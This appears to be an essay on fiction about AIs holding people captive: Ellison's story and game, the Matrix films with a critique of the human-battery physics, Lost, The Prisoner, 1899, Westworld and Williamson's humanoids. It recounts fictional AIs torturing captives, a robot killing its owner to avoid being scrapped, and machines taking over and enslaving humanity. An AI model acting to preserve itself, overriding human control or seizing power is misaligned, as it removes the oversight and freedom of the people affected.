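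In a 1987 essay, Joseph Francavilla compared Ted to Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity and suffered endlessly for it. He saw AM as the dark half of human nature and Ted as the fire-bringing half, with neither able to defeat the other. He returned to this idea in a 1994 essay on the "divided self", which discusses the story alongside Ellison's "Shatterday", about a man who phones his own home and hears himself answer.

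Withers (2017), in *Medieval and Futuristic Hells*, traced the story's debts to Dante's *Inferno*. Ellison wrote in a preface that he "had to go into the future to write the story", and Withers replied that he had really gone into the Middle Ages. Like the *Inferno*, the story has an underground setting, travellers who pass through a series of horrible places, and punishments shaped to each person. But Dante's sinners are in hell for what they did, whereas nobody in Ellison's story has clearly done anything to deserve AM's torture.

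### The 1995 game

The computer game, which Cyberdreams published under the story's title in 1995, gave the prisoners the guilt that the story lacks. Ellison despised video games, but he helped design this one and voiced AM. He worked with David Sears, a magazine writer who had never made a game before and whose colleagues in the industry doubted that anyone could turn this story into one. Sears found a way to adapt it by asking Ellison why AM had saved these particular people. They decided to give each prisoner a separate scenario, which AM builds around that person's past.

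Gorrister blames himself for his wife's committal to a mental institution. He finds her hanging from a meat hook in a freezer, and Ellison told Toperzer that the player can continue only by having Gorrister forgive her and take her down from the hook. The game makes Benny a former officer who killed his own men, and he has to learn compassion in a Stone Age village that holds lotteries for human sacrifice. Ted is a con man in a castle full of liars. Nimdok worked as a doctor in the Nazi camps, and AM uses the results of his research to keep its captives alive.

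Ellen is an engineer this time, with a history of her own. She is terrified of enclosed spaces and the colour yellow because a man dressed in yellow raped her in a lift, and in her scenario she confronts him and fights back. She has much more substance than she did in the story. Her scenario is also oddly different from the men's, because most of them have to atone for something they did, while she has to overcome something that was done to her.

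In the game, players can behave well or badly. Good acts raise a "spiritual barometer", which improves the character's chances in the final confrontation with AM. The Russian and Chinese computers, which have survived as separate minds inside AM, secretly help the captives. One captive then enters AM's mind as data and tries to shut down its id, ego and superego, Freud's three parts of the mind. A decent enough person can beat AM in the game, whereas captives in the story can escape only by dying.

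Jeff Cork interviewed the development team for *Game Informer* in 2012, and the magazine reprinted his feature as *What Is I Have No Mouth, And I Must Scream?* (Cork, 2025) when Night Dive Studios brought the game to modern consoles in March 2025. The people involved don't quite agree about how Benny changed from a gay scientist into a brutal soldier. Sears recalled that the first script kept Benny gay. Ellison told Toperzer that he didn't really know why they had changed this, but guessed that he and Sears had wanted one character whose body would show AM's callousness. David Mullich, the producer, told Kotaku that Sears had left the project before he joined. Looking back, Mullich thought they might have missed an opportunity.

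Ellison and Sears also disagreed about the ending. Ellison told the company from the start that he would create a game nobody could win, and he was still describing it that way in 2013. Sears remembered persuading him that a game with only bad endings was a mistake. The finished game has seven endings, and in five of them the last character played becomes the mouthless creature from the story. In the best one, AM and the other two computers shut down for good, and 750 people hibernating on the Moon wake up to resettle the Earth. Explosions usually kill the bodies of all five captives, but the chosen captive lives on as data to watch over the computers.

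## How does captivity work in The Matrix, and does its premise hold?

Unlike AM, the machines in *The Matrix* (1999) have a practical use for their captives, whose bodies supply power. They run a simulated world to keep those bodies alive and quiet. SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The* describes the false world as a collective simulation of 1999, so the people a captive meets there are mostly other captives. The Wachowskis worked out the prison in some detail over four films and a set of animated shorts, but the idea of using people as a power source is much harder to defend.

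### The war and the darkened sky

Morpheus, the captain of a small crew of free people, tells the hero, Neo, what little he knows of the history. Early in the twenty-first century, people built an AI that produced a race of machines, and a war followed. Morpheus doesn't know who struck first, but he knows that people blackened the sky, hoping to disable the machines, which ran on solar power. He guesses that the present year is about 2199.

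"The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in *The Animatrix* (2003), tells the rest of the backstory and portrays humans unfavorably. A domestic robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, who was about to have it scrapped, and explains at its trial that it did not want to die. Governments respond by destroying robots in huge numbers. The survivors found a country, Zero One, whose factories soon outcompete everyone else's. The United Nations refuses to admit Zero One, and human governments blockade and then bomb it. The machines survive the bombing and start taking territory. Human commanders cover the sky as a last resort, but the machines, which have been studying their prisoners, learn to run on the energy of the human body and win the war. Their ambassador comes to the United Nations to accept humanity's surrender, then sets off a nuclear bomb that destroys New York.

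The machines wanted to live alongside people and asked to do so before they took anyone captive. The power plant begins as a wartime measure, and its first inmates are in effect prisoners of war.

### Pods, agents and phone lines

The machines grow people in vast fields instead of letting them be born in the ordinary way, and feed them the liquefied dead. Each person is kept in a pod of fluid, with cables plugged into the head and spine. The cables supply every sensation of life in a large city at the end of the twentieth century. When Neo leaves his pod, his muscles have wasted and his eyes hurt, because he has never used them.

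Inside the simulation, Neo is Thomas Anderson, a programmer who works as a hacker at night and suspects that something is wrong with the world. Morpheus offers him a blue pill, which will let him forget the matter, or a red pill, which will show him the truth. The red pill is part of a program that traces where his body is among the pods, so that Morpheus's crew can find him and pick him up.

The guards are agents, programs that look like government men in suits. An agent can take over the body of anyone still connected, so any passer-by could become a guard. Morpheus's crew broadcast themselves into the simulation from a hovercraft and leave it through telephone lines, which the agents try to cut. Anyone who dies inside dies outside too because, as Morpheus puts it, the body can't live without the mind. He also warns Neo that most captives depend on the system so completely that they would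 fight to protect it. Hardly any captives therefore need guarding, and some will help guard the others.

Cypher, one of the crew, has spent nine years eating protein slop in the cold and wants to go back. He agrees to betray Morpheus if the agents will return him to a pod, where he will be rich in the simulation and have no memory of having left. He kills three of his crewmates before a fourth kills him. The agents capture Morpheus and try to extract the access codes for Zion, the last human city, deep underground. Neo and Trinity, the crew member who first contacted him, rescue Morpheus, but Agent Smith shoots Neo dead. Trinity tells Neo's body that she loves him. He revives, able to see the simulation as code, and destroys Smith with little effort.

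Smith is an exception to the machines' general indifference. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Matrix (1999)*, he tells Morpheus that he hates "this zoo, this prison" and above all the smell of people. He wants the codes because he will be free to leave once Zion is gone. Like AM, he is a jailer who can't get out, but his disgust is personal, and the system would run just as well without it.

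### Why the first versions failed

Smith also tells Morpheus that the first Matrix was a perfect world in which nobody suffered. No one would accept it, and "entire crops were lost". Some of the machines thought they lacked the programming language to describe a perfect world. Smith thinks humans define their reality through misery, so they kept trying to wake up from a life without any.

In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, tells Neo that after the paradise failed, he built a second version with all the violence of human history in it, and that failed too. This counts against Smith's theory, because if people only needed misery, the second version should have worked. Another program, the Oracle, found the solution while studying the human mind. Nearly everyone would accept the simulation as long as they had a choice, even one they were barely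 conscious of. O’Connor (2003), in *Choice*, quoted the Architect as putting the acceptance rate at "nearly 99.9%", while The Matrix 101, a fan guide, gives it as over 99%.

The films never show an ordinary captive making this choice, and it is hard to say what it consists of. O'Connor suggested, half-jokingly, that it was voting. It isn't consent in any useful sense, because the captives don't know what they are agreeing to. It serves more to reduce resistance, since a person who half-senses that they could refuse apparently fights less than one who can't refuse at all.

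If one person in a thousand refuses the simulation, that is a million people in a population of a billion, and the Architect says they would eventually crash the system if nobody dealt with them. So the machines let some of them escape and build Zion, then destroy the city when it grows too large. They have done this five times already. The prophecy of "the One", the saviour Morpheus takes Neo to be, is also part of the design. The One is supposed to go to the machines' central computer, restart the Matrix, and choose 23 people to found the next Zion. If he refuses, the Matrix will crash and kill everybody connected to it, while the machines kill everybody in Zion.

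Neo thinks the Architect must be bluffing, because the machines need people for power. The Architect replies, "There are levels of survival we are prepared to accept" (quoted in Fandom's *Architect*). All five of Neo's predecessors gave in. Neo refuses because he wants to save Trinity, who is about to die elsewhere in the Matrix.

The second film therefore makes the first film's escape look much worse. People do leave their pods, and Zion is a real place, but the machines decide how long it lasts. In *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), Neo gets better terms. Smith, now a rogue program, has copied himself over everyone in the Matrix, and the machines can't stop him, so Neo offers to do it in exchange for peace. Neo lets Smith overwrite him too, which lets the machines delete every Smith at once but kills Neo. The machines call off their attack on Zion, and the Architect agrees to free anyone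 who wants to leave.

### The Analyst's version

*The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), which Lana Wachowski directed without her sister, takes place sixty years later. During the peace, so many people left the Matrix that the machines ran short of power and fought a war among themselves. A program called the Analyst has replaced the Architect. He has rebuilt the bodies of Neo and Trinity, who both died in the third film, and put them back in pods. In the new simulation, Neo is a famous designer of a video game called *The Matrix*. The Analyst poses as his therapist and prescribes him blue pills. Trinity is married with children and sometimes goes to the same café as Neo.

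The Analyst thinks his predecessor, the Architect, wasted time on equations and should have paid attention to feelings. He has found that people produce more power when they long for something they can't have and fear losing what they have. Neo and Trinity produce the most when he keeps them close but never together. The Architect kept people quiet by letting them half-choose the simulation, while the Analyst keeps them slightly miserable and expects them to stay because they prefer certainty to freedom.

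The Analyst is wrong about Trinity, at least. She remembers who she is, rejects her invented family and escapes with Neo. They return to tell him that they intend to remake his world. He remains confident that most of its inhabitants won't want to leave, and the film doesn't show whether he is right.

Warner Bros. has confirmed a fifth film, which Drew Goddard will direct with Lana Wachowski as a producer, according to Dunn's *Warner Bros. Confirms Fifth MATRIX Movie, But Who Will Star?* (August 2026). In September, Begeek's *Matrix 5 avance sans Lilly Wachowski, mais ce n'est pas encore fait* (2026) reported that the project still had no final go-ahead and that Goddard did not want to proceed without the approval of both Wachowski sisters. He was still writing the film in October, when Begeek's *Matrix 5 avance enfin, mais son horizon de sortie reste très lointain* (2026) gave 2029 as a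 possible release year.

### The power plant in numbers

Morpheus tells Neo that people produce more "bio-electricity" than a 120-volt battery and more than 25,000 BTUs (British thermal units, about 1,055 joules each) of heat. The comparison with a battery means very little, because volts don't measure energy. The heat figure has no unit of time, and anyone gives off 25,000 BTUs eventually. WhatCulture's *The Matrix* uses a rate of 356 BTUs an hour for someone at rest, at which 25,000 BTUs would take nearly three days.

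The body's only source of energy is food. A diet of 2,000 kcal a day supplies about 8.4 million joules, or about 97 watts averaged over the day. Someone lying in a pod does no work on anything outside, so as long as their weight stays the same, all 97 watts end up as heat. This includes the energy used by the nerves' electrical activity, so "bio-electricity" is not an extra supply. Dedoimedo, a personal website, uses a similar figure of 100 to 120 watts for a person at rest in its analysis of the film's physics.

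If Morpheus means 25,000 BTUs a day, he is claiming about 305 watts, three times what the diet supplies. A captive would need about 6,300 kcal a day to sustain that output, roughly what a professional cyclist uses on a hard stage of the Tour de France.

| Estimate for one person | Average power |
|---|---|
| Diet of 2,000 kcal a day | 97 W of heat |
| WhatCulture's 356 BTUs an hour | 104 W of heat |
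| Dedoimedo's figure for a person at rest | 100–120 W of heat |
| Morpheus's 25,000 BTUs, if per day | 305 W of heat |
| Most work obtainable from the 97 W, between 37°C and 20°C | about 5 W |

The last row matters most because machines can't run on lukewarm heat directly. They need an engine to turn it into work, and the laws of thermodynamics limit the fraction of heat any engine can convert to 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), with both measured from absolute zero in kelvins. A body at 37°C is at 310 kelvins and a room at 20°C is at 293, so the limit is about 5.5%. A perfect engine would get roughly 5 watts out of each person, enough for a small LED bulb, and a real engine would get less. A billion people would yield about 5 gigawatts, the output of around five large nuclear reactors. The machines would have to run the pods, the agents and a simulated civilisation on that power.

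A sunless Earth might be much colder than 20°C, and at −40°C the limit rises to about 25%, or 24 watts a person. But the machines could get more electricity by burning the food. Fire is much hotter than a person, and an ordinary power station turns at least a third of its heat into electricity. The same 2,000 kcal would therefore yield at least 32 watts, with no prisoners to look after. The Analyst's discovery doesn't solve this problem, because an anxious captive may burn more energy but only by using up more food.

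The machines must also supply the energy to grow the humans' food, since nothing grows without light. Game Rant points out that they would have to put at least as much energy into their human fields as they hoped to take out. Feeding the dead to the living barely helps, because an adult body holds somewhat more than 100,000 kcal, enough to sustain one other person for about two months.

Morpheus also says that the machines combine human energy "with a form of fusion", a remark that Syfy calls almost a throwaway. It is fatal to the premise, because machines with working fusion reactors don't need people. A script dated April 1996 that circulates online has a slightly better version, in which the fusion reaction needs only a small electric charge to start. People would then supply that charge, but a charged capacitor could do the same job without a simulated world.

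Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, defended the premise while conceding that people are a terrible power source. He suggested that the machines know this. In *Revolutions*, a program explains that any program without a purpose must be deleted in the machines' world. Wheeler guessed that after the war this law would have required the machines to kill all their captured humans, and that some machines would have refused. In his account, using people as batteries gave every human a purpose, however useless, and so avoided a civil war among the machines. He took the failed paradise as a sign that the machines had been trying to be kind.

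Wheeler's theory explains why a society with fusion would bother with pods, and it fits the Architect's remark that the machines could survive without people. But the evidence for kindness is thin, since a paradise might just have seemed the easiest way to keep the crop alive. The theory also fits badly with *Resurrections*, which came out after he first proposed it and in which losing the power humans generate causes a war among the machines. Screen Rant complained that the film kept the battery premise when it could have repaired it. If Wheeler is right, the machines are not indifferent to people, and the captivity is a shabby compromise between the machines that wanted people dead and those that didn't.

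### Were the people originally processors?

Fans often say that the Wachowskis had a better original idea, in which the machines used human brains as processors in an enormous computer, and that the studio replaced the processors with batteries because it thought audiences wouldn't understand. The story is popular partly because it would explain why the machines need a simulation. If they only wanted heat, they could have kept people unconscious, or used cows, as Wheeler and many others have suggested. Using people as processors would require working brains, and perhaps a working brain needs a world to live in.

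First-hand confirmation of this story is much harder to find. Game Rant writes that the Wachowskis have said they planned a neural network made of people, but treats the studio's reason for dropping it as rumour. Wheeler calls the whole story a persistent rumour. Screen Rant refers to a DVD commentary by the Wachowskis that mentions a different idea, but the commentary on the original disc is by the actor Carrie-Anne Moss, the editor and the visual effects supervisor. In an article from the American Society of Cinematographers, Lana Wachowski says that "hardly anybody in town even understood" the script. That supports the claim that executives were baffled, but she is complaining about reactions to the whole plot, and she mentions the idea of a simulated universe rather than processors. The battery speech was already in the 1996 script, three years before the film came out.

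The machines do use human brains for computing in Neil Gaiman's "Goliath" (1999), a short story for the film's website. Its narrator, an unusually large man, notices the world jumping and resetting around him. He learns that his brain is one of those the machines use, and that they have grown him to be a pilot. Aliens are bombarding the Earth, and he flies a ship on a one-way mission to destroy theirs. Matrix Resolutions' *Matrix Comics*, a fan analysis of the illustrated version, concludes that people supply the machines with power, processing and memory, and that the Matrix is one giant brain in which each person is a neuron.

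Gaiman later recalled that he wrote the story from a film script sent to him before the release. His copy could have had processors in it, but a script from 1996 has batteries, so it seems more likely that Gaiman noticed the problem and improved on the idea, and that readers later took his version for the original. An earlier draft with processors may exist, but the public evidence for one is weak.

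The version in which the machines use human brains as processors also has problems. A brain does a great deal on about 20 watts, but most of that work is running a person's life. If the captives lead full simulated lives, it isn't clear how much capacity their brains would have left for anything else.

### Would the captives be wrong about everything?

The film set off a short boom in philosophy books, most of which, according to SF Encyclopedia, suffered from ignoring written science fiction that had handled the same questions more vigorously. The best-known argument the film prompted is David Chalmers's "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003), which he wrote for the film's website. Chalmers argued that a person who had always lived in a simulation like the film's would be right about most things, whereas Descartes and most people since have assumed that someone in a perfect illusion would be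 wrong about nearly everything.

He began by asking what the hypothesis "I have always been in a matrix" really amounts to. He broke it into three claims:

1. Beings outside the physical world created it.
2. Physical processes, at the lowest level, are made of computation.
3. Minds are outside the physical world, though they interact with it.

Each of these claims would be startling news, but none implies that there are no tables. When physicists discovered that atoms are mostly empty space, sensible people concluded that furniture was made of something unexpected, not that it didn't exist. Chalmers thought we should respond the same way if the level beneath quarks turned out to be bits in a computer. Since the three claims together describe the same situation as being in a matrix, a person in a matrix can correctly believe that there is a table in the room.

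On this view, several characters in *The Matrix* are mistaken about what is real. Cypher says he knows his steak doesn't exist, but it does, and it is made of bits. Neo passes a restaurant where he used to eat noodles and says that none of his memories happened, but Chalmers would say that he really did eat there. This is easier to accept for Neo, whose friends in the shared simulation had minds of their own, than for the minds in the boxes of Lem's Professor Corcoran, each of which is alone with a set of recordings.

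The main objection is that a simulated table is only a description of a table, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. Real tables take up space, while the parts of a memory chip that represent a table's four legs may be scattered. Chalmers answers that physics describes only how things relate to and affect one another, not what they are in themselves. The simulated table has all the right relations to the simulated floor, and for a person who has always lived there, "space" means whatever has played that role in their experience. Anyone who thinks there is more to space than that will not be convinced. The disagreement is about the nature of physical objects, which the film can't settle.

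The argument resembles Putnam's point that a brain that has always lived in a vat can't mean real vats by "vat". Both work badly for somebody who grew up outside. *The Matrix* also adds a complication that Chalmers's simplest case lacks, because the machines copied a civilisation that had really existed, along with its languages. Perhaps Neo's word "noodles" still refers to real noodles through those copies, in which case he may never have eaten any.

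Even if Chalmers is right, the captives have many false beliefs. They have the date wrong by about two centuries, think human beings run the Earth, and don't know that their bodies are lying in pods. To hide the prison, the machines would have to deceive them about exactly these things, but could leave them with true beliefs about ordinary objects such as tables. Robert Nozick's experience machine raises the separate question of whether such a life could be worth living anyway.

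### The simulation argument

Nick Bostrom's "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" came out in the same year as Chalmers's essay, and people often remember it as an argument that we are living in one. What Bostrom actually argued is that at least one of three things is very probably true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive long enough to acquire vast computing power.
2. Almost none of those that do survive run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
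3. We are almost certainly in a simulation.

Let *F* be the fraction of civilisations that reach the advanced stage, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations each of them runs. If each simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is *FN* ÷ (*FN* + 1). Suppose that only 1% of civilisations reach that stage and only 1% of those run ancestor simulations, but each of these runs a million. Then *F* is 0.01 and *N* is 10,000, so *FN* is 100. There are a hundred simulated histories for every real one, and about 99% of the people are simulated. Avoiding that result requires *FN* to be small, which means accepting the first or the second possibility.

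Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three possibilities. His argument assumes that a computer could have experiences, and that people who can't tell which group they belong to should go by the size of the groups. Many philosophers accept the second assumption in ordinary cases but doubt it here. The argument is also uncomfortable because it uses what we know about computers to conclude that our whole world may be fake, and if it is, we know very little about the computers running it. None of this supports the people who have come to believe, sometimes with violent results, that the film is literally true.

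Unlike the captives in the Matrix, the people in Bostrom's simulations are programs, as are Lem's boxed minds and the captives in *The Amazing Digital Circus*. They have no bodies in pods for a red pill to trace.

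## What does Lost add, when it has no AI captor?

Nobody explains the island to the castaways in *Lost* the way Morpheus explains the Matrix to Neo. "There is no Johnny the explainer on the show," Damon Lindelof, one of its creators, said in ABC News' *'Lost' Producers Promise a Showdown Now, Answers Later* (2007). The captives have to work out the island's rules from what they find there, and the audience works from the same evidence.

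In Lost, a flight from Sydney to Los Angeles crashes on a Pacific island, a thousand miles off course, and about seventy of the 324 people on board survive. At first, they don't know there are any rules. A polar bear charges out of the jungle. A column of smoke that makes mechanical noises kills the pilot. John Locke, who used a wheelchair before the crash, can now walk. The survivors then learn that other people already live on the island, and that one of them has been posing as a survivor.

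In the first three seasons, most episodes cut between the island and one character's earlier life. Kate is a fugitive, Sawyer is a con man, and Sayid tortured prisoners for the Iraqi Republican Guard. Many of them had crossed paths before they boarded the plane. Lavery (2011) reports in *Lost and Long-Term Television Narrative* that Lindelof and his fellow showrunner Carlton Cuse called these encounters "Lost crosses". So each captive's past is evidence about why they are on the island. Hurley, for example, won a lottery with the numbers 4, 8, 15, 16, 23 and 42 and has had terrible luck ever since. The survivors find the same numbers on a hatch in the forest floor.

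The last season explains that Jacob, the island's guardian, had visited several of the survivors years earlier and given each possible successor a number. In Time's *Lost Endweek*, an interview from April 2010, Lindelof said the writers could have left open whether Locke was right that something had brought the survivors there for a reason, but they decided that he was. Jacob picked people who were already lonely. Most of them are dead by the time he lets the last few decide who will replace him, but that is still more of a choice than AM or the Architect gives anyone.

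### The computer in the Swan

The hatch leads to the Swan, an underground station that a scientific group called the Dharma Initiative built in the 1970s. A man named Desmond lives there. Every 108 minutes he types Hurley's six numbers, which add up to 108, into an old computer and presses a key to restart a timer. The man who taught him the job told him he was saving the world.

According to an instruction film, since an "incident" two people at a time have had to enter the code, in tours of 540 days, or 7,200 entries. The film doesn't describe the incident or what the code does. Desmond has been there for three years, and no replacements have come, because the Dharma Initiative's people are dead.

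When the survivors break in, Desmond runs away and they take over his shifts. Locke believes in the task, while Jack, a surgeon and the group's leader, suspects a trick. They have some evidence that the danger is real, since something behind a thick concrete wall is magnetic enough to tug at a key around Jack's neck. But their prisoner in the station tells Locke that he once let the timer run out and nothing happened. Locke then finds a second Dharma station, the Pearl, with its own film. That film tells the Pearl's staff to watch the people in the Swan on monitors and take notes on them as subjects in a psychological experiment.

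Locke watches the Pearl film with Mr. Eko, a former drug lord who now lives as a priest. Locke concludes that he has been wasting his life, but Eko thinks the work matters more than ever, and Locke has to lock him out of the computer room to let the timer run down. Desmond, who has come back, helps Locke until he looks at a printed log from the Pearl. It records a system failure on 22 September 2004, which was both the day he entered the code late and the day the plane crashed. Desmond realizes that he probably brought the plane down. Locke smashes the computer anyway. The timer reaches zero, metal objects fly across the room, and Locke admits that he was wrong. Desmond can stop the surge only by turning a fail-safe key, which destroys the station.

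Lost gives a very good picture of people serving a system they cannot inspect. Each time somebody enters the code, nothing happens, which is what they would expect whether the code prevents a disaster or does nothing. Even seven thousand entries don't help them decide which is true. They could find out by stopping, but if the code does prevent a disaster, they might not survive to use the answer. Most of what they know about the machine comes from films by an organization that told different groups different things.

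Locke's original policy seems sensible, even though his certainty wasn't, because typing six numbers is a small effort compared with a catastrophe. But the same reasoning would keep people at a keyboard for any task, however pointless, if someone had described a bad enough disaster. Desmond escapes this problem by finding the Pearl's record of what happened the last time the system failed. The Pearl's staff kept an accurate log, even though they were wrong about the Swan and may have been the ones being fooled, since their notebooks went down a tube and piled up unread in a field.

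The computer has no mind and isn't a captor. Desmond could walk out whenever he liked if he were willing to risk being wrong. *Lost* also reverses the usual lesson about suspicion, since the person who suspects a fraud in the Swan is wrong and nearly kills everybody, while those who suspect one in "The Tunnel Under the World" and *The Matrix* are right.

The series says little about how the code works. Bernadette Bosky, reviewing it for Strange Horizons, thought the writers were right to leave the science unexplained, partly because most people use technology without understanding it. She also noted that for most of the series the smoke monster could have been an automatic defence built by Dharma or someone else. If the writers had confirmed this, *Lost* would at least have had an artificial guard, but the monster turns out to be Jacob's brother.

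### What viewers guessed

One of the earliest theories about the island was that it was purgatory, and Geek Frontiers lists the reasons people gave for it. Jack tells Kate, "Three days ago, we all died." Characters also tended to die soon after making peace with their pasts. Mr. Eko's death seemed to fit too, though the monster kills him just after he refuses to repent. Because the theory can explain both kinds of death, they are a weak test of it.

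Other viewers thought the island was an experiment. They were partly right, because Dharma had done research there (hence the polar bears), but that research had ended before the crash. *Lost is solved* (Camden, 2006), a personal blog post from July 2006, passed on a supposed solution in which the United Nations had built the island, the crash had never happened, and the survivors were living in virtual reality. The post shows that this theory was going around, but not how many people took it seriously.

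Lindelof and Cuse denied the purgatory theory early, telling The Honolulu Advertiser in May 2006 that the survivors were not dead and that the story was not one character's dream or hallucination. Lindelof added that fans didn't seem to care what the producers said. At a 2014 reunion, reported in The Playlist's *10th Anniversary 'Lost' PaleyFest Panel*, he recalled telling people all along that the island was real, which would rule out a simulation too.

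The producers were telling the truth about purgatory, but viewers had some excuse for not believing them. In the early years, the producers had also suggested that everything would have a scientific explanation. When Time asked what had become of that, Lindelof said that part of their role had been to reassure the audience, and compared it to promising his two-year-old that there was no monster in the closet.

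### What the finale establishes

The island is a real place with a light at its core, and if that light goes out, the rest of the world will end too. In the finale, Jack lets the light go out so that Jacob's brother becomes mortal and can be killed. Jack then goes down to restore it and dies of his injuries in the jungle, as a plane carries Kate, Sawyer and four others away. Hurley becomes the new guardian, and Ben Linus, who once led the island's earlier inhabitants, becomes his assistant. When Hurley worries that people can't leave, Ben tells him that this was only how Jacob ran things, which suggests that the captivity was largely one guardian's policy and that his successor can drop it.

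The confusion comes from a second storyline that runs throughout the last season, in which the plane landed safely. This world is an afterlife where the characters meet before moving on, but most viewers reasonably took it for an alternate universe, because some of the characters had just set off a hydrogen bomb in 1977 to try to prevent the crash. Jack's father explains the afterlife to him in a church, and says that some of the others there died before Jack and "some of them long after you", so they can't all have died in the crash.

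Many people still believe that the characters were dead the whole time. Den of Geek's *Lost Ending Explained* traces the mistake to the night of the broadcast, when the *New York Times* review got a key element wrong. It also partly blames the series for including any kind of purgatory after years of denials that the island was one. ABC also ran shots of the plane's wreckage on an empty beach under the closing credits, which some viewers took as a last clue that nobody had survived.

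Within days, an ABC spokesperson told Fernandez (2010), in *ABC sets the record straight about the series finale's plane crash images*, that the pictures were not part of the story and were there to let viewers "decompress" before the news. Fernandez wrote that the network had added them without the producers. But Cuse later said, according to Jackson in *How a network note accidentally changed how fans interpreted the 'Lost' series finale*, that an executive had asked for some sort of pause and the producers had used leftover footage from the first season. In both accounts, the pictures had no meaning in the story.

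Lindelof thinks the people who got it wrong stopped watching around the third season and came back for the finale. He asks them to identify Lapidus and Faraday, two important characters from the later seasons, and says they can't, though he admits this isn't proof.

### From the Village to New York

*The Prisoner*, a British series of seventeen episodes (1967–1968), had already put a captive in a place he couldn't identify. A former secret agent wakes in the Village, a pretty seaside resort where everyone has a number instead of a name, and he is Number Six. A series of officials called Number Two try to find out why he resigned, while he tries to escape and to discover who Number One is. When he pulls off Number One's mask, he sees his own face. SF Encyclopedia's *Prisoner, The* takes this to suggest that people may build their own prisons, and finds a possible clue in the opening of nearly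 every episode. Number Six asks, "Who is Number One?" and is told, "You are Number Six," which answers his question if it is heard as "You are, Number Six."

The Village has a powerful computer, the General, which can supposedly answer any question. Number Six destroys it by asking "Why?" The Swan's computer can't be destroyed with a question, because it only takes six numbers as input.

TVLine's *Modern TV Classics Like Lost And Twin Peaks Were Influenced By This* quotes J. J. Abrams, the other main creator of *Lost*, as saying that there are elements of *The Prisoner* in both *Lost* and his spy drama *Alias*. But in a longer version of the quotation, in The Unmutual's *LOST PRISONER*, he connects the idea of an agency controlling the hero's destiny with *Alias*.

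Baran bo Odar and Jantje Friese, who made the German series *1899* (2022), are more specific about their debt to *Lost*. In Netflix Tudum's *'1899' Ending Explained* (2022), Odar remembered being absorbed in *Lost* and googling what its numbers meant. He and Friese wanted their own viewers to have the same fun. Their series follows passengers on a steamship to New York who hallucinate and find tunnels into landscapes from their own memories. The ship is a simulation, and the passengers have lived through the same week many times. Odar said that one clue comes about ten minutes into the first episode, when everybody lifts a teacup at the same moment and one woman's arm glitches.

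Maura, the heroine of *1899*, helped create the simulation and then lost her memory of it, so she is her own jailer, somewhat as Number Six is. Her brother has since taken control. She wakes on a spaceship in 2099, and SF Encyclopedia's *1899* points out that this may be another layer of simulation. Netflix cancelled the series after one season of a planned three, leaving the question unresolved. As far as the story got, a computer produces the false world but a human runs it, so *1899* is not quite an AI-captivity story either.

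*Westworld* (2016–2022) eventually becomes a story about AI holding people captive. At first the captives are robots called hosts, who live in a theme park, don't know what they are, and lose their memories each time a guest kills them. In the third season, an AI called Rehoboam predicts what people will do and steers their lives. The man who appears to control it takes instructions from it through an earpiece. The hosts help free humanity from Rehoboam, but in the fourth season one of them, Charlotte Hale, enslaves humanity. She uses flies to spread a parasite that makes people controllable. It works better on children than on adults, so the takeover takes about a generation. By then, New York is a park that hosts visit for fun, and most of the humans living there don't know it.

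The season hides this for four episodes by cutting between scenes set 23 years apart as if they were happening at the same time. Lisa Joy, the show's co-creator, told TheWrap that the writers wanted to take away a human being's sense of agency, just as they had once taken away the robots'. The Ringer's *The Internet Is Spoiling TV* (2016) called *Lost* the "shared ancestor" of *Westworld* and other dramas whose writers have to stay ahead of viewers trying to guess the twist.

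### What the form does to its audience

A puzzle-box series such as *Lost* has a commercial reason to keep its captives where they are, because the show would end if one of them learned everything or got home. Until ABC agreed in 2007 to end *Lost* three years later, the writers didn't know how long their mysteries had to last. In The A.V. Club's 2008 interview *Lost's Damon Lindelof and Carlton Cuse*, Lindelof said the writers had locked several characters in cages for a run of episodes during the negotiations over the end date, and had felt caged themselves.

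Viewers meanwhile have months to think. The media scholar Jason Mittell calls what they do "forensic fandom". His *Forensic Fandom and the Drillable Text* gives the example of Lostpedia, a wiki where fans decoded episodes together and collected theories. Fans on such sites usually ask who is behind everything and how the characters could get out. Series like *Westworld* and *1899* reward these questions, because there really is a hidden controller or machine, and an odd detail is a fault in the illusion.

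The wreckage footage shows how the habit can go wrong. Cuse thought viewers were so used to everything in *Lost* having a purpose that they found one in pictures chosen to fill a gap. This is a single case, and nobody counted how many people were misled, but it is unusually clear because the people responsible agree that there was no message. Lindelof had noticed the same thing earlier with the clues that fans discovered online, and he compared the fans to children on an Easter egg hunt who sometimes find things their parents didn't hide.

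People can look for a controller without believing in one, though. In *Getting Lost*, Jenkins (2006) drew on his earlier study of people who discussed *Twin Peaks* online while it aired. Most of those with elaborate theories about the murderer knew their theories were probably wrong. They were showing that they could rearrange the story and still make every piece fit, and he was sure that many *Lost* fans were doing the same. He thought this was most fun in the middle of a series, when there were plenty of clues and the writers hadn't yet ruled much out. Four years before the finale, he also predicted that the ending would almost certainly disappoint these fans.

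## What if the captor means well and the life it gives is pleasant?

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the captors are small black robots called humanoids. When they arrive, they truthfully explain that they exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they offer this service for free.

Underhill sells a cruder kind of robot in a small town. He soon goes out of business, and then the humanoids start guarding him. They drive and cook for him, because cars and kitchen knives are dangerous. They rebuild his house with doors that only a humanoid can open. They disapprove of novels, because novels tend to be about unhappy people in danger. They forbid suicide, and they operate on the brains of people who stay miserable.

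Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. His earlier research had led to a war that ruined his home planet, so he designed servants that nobody could misuse, which meant that nobody could change their instructions either. He and Underhill try and fail to destroy the humanoids' central brain from a distance. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who comes back cheerful and remembers nothing of his former life. Underhill quickly assures them that he is happy too, and rides home with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

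Williamson wrote the story soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, when he was worried about what well-meant inventions might do in the long run. His humanoids never malfunction. They have instructions both to obey people and to guard them, and when somebody wants to do something slightly risky, these instructions conflict and the humanoids always choose to guard them.

### An AI that cannot let anyone die

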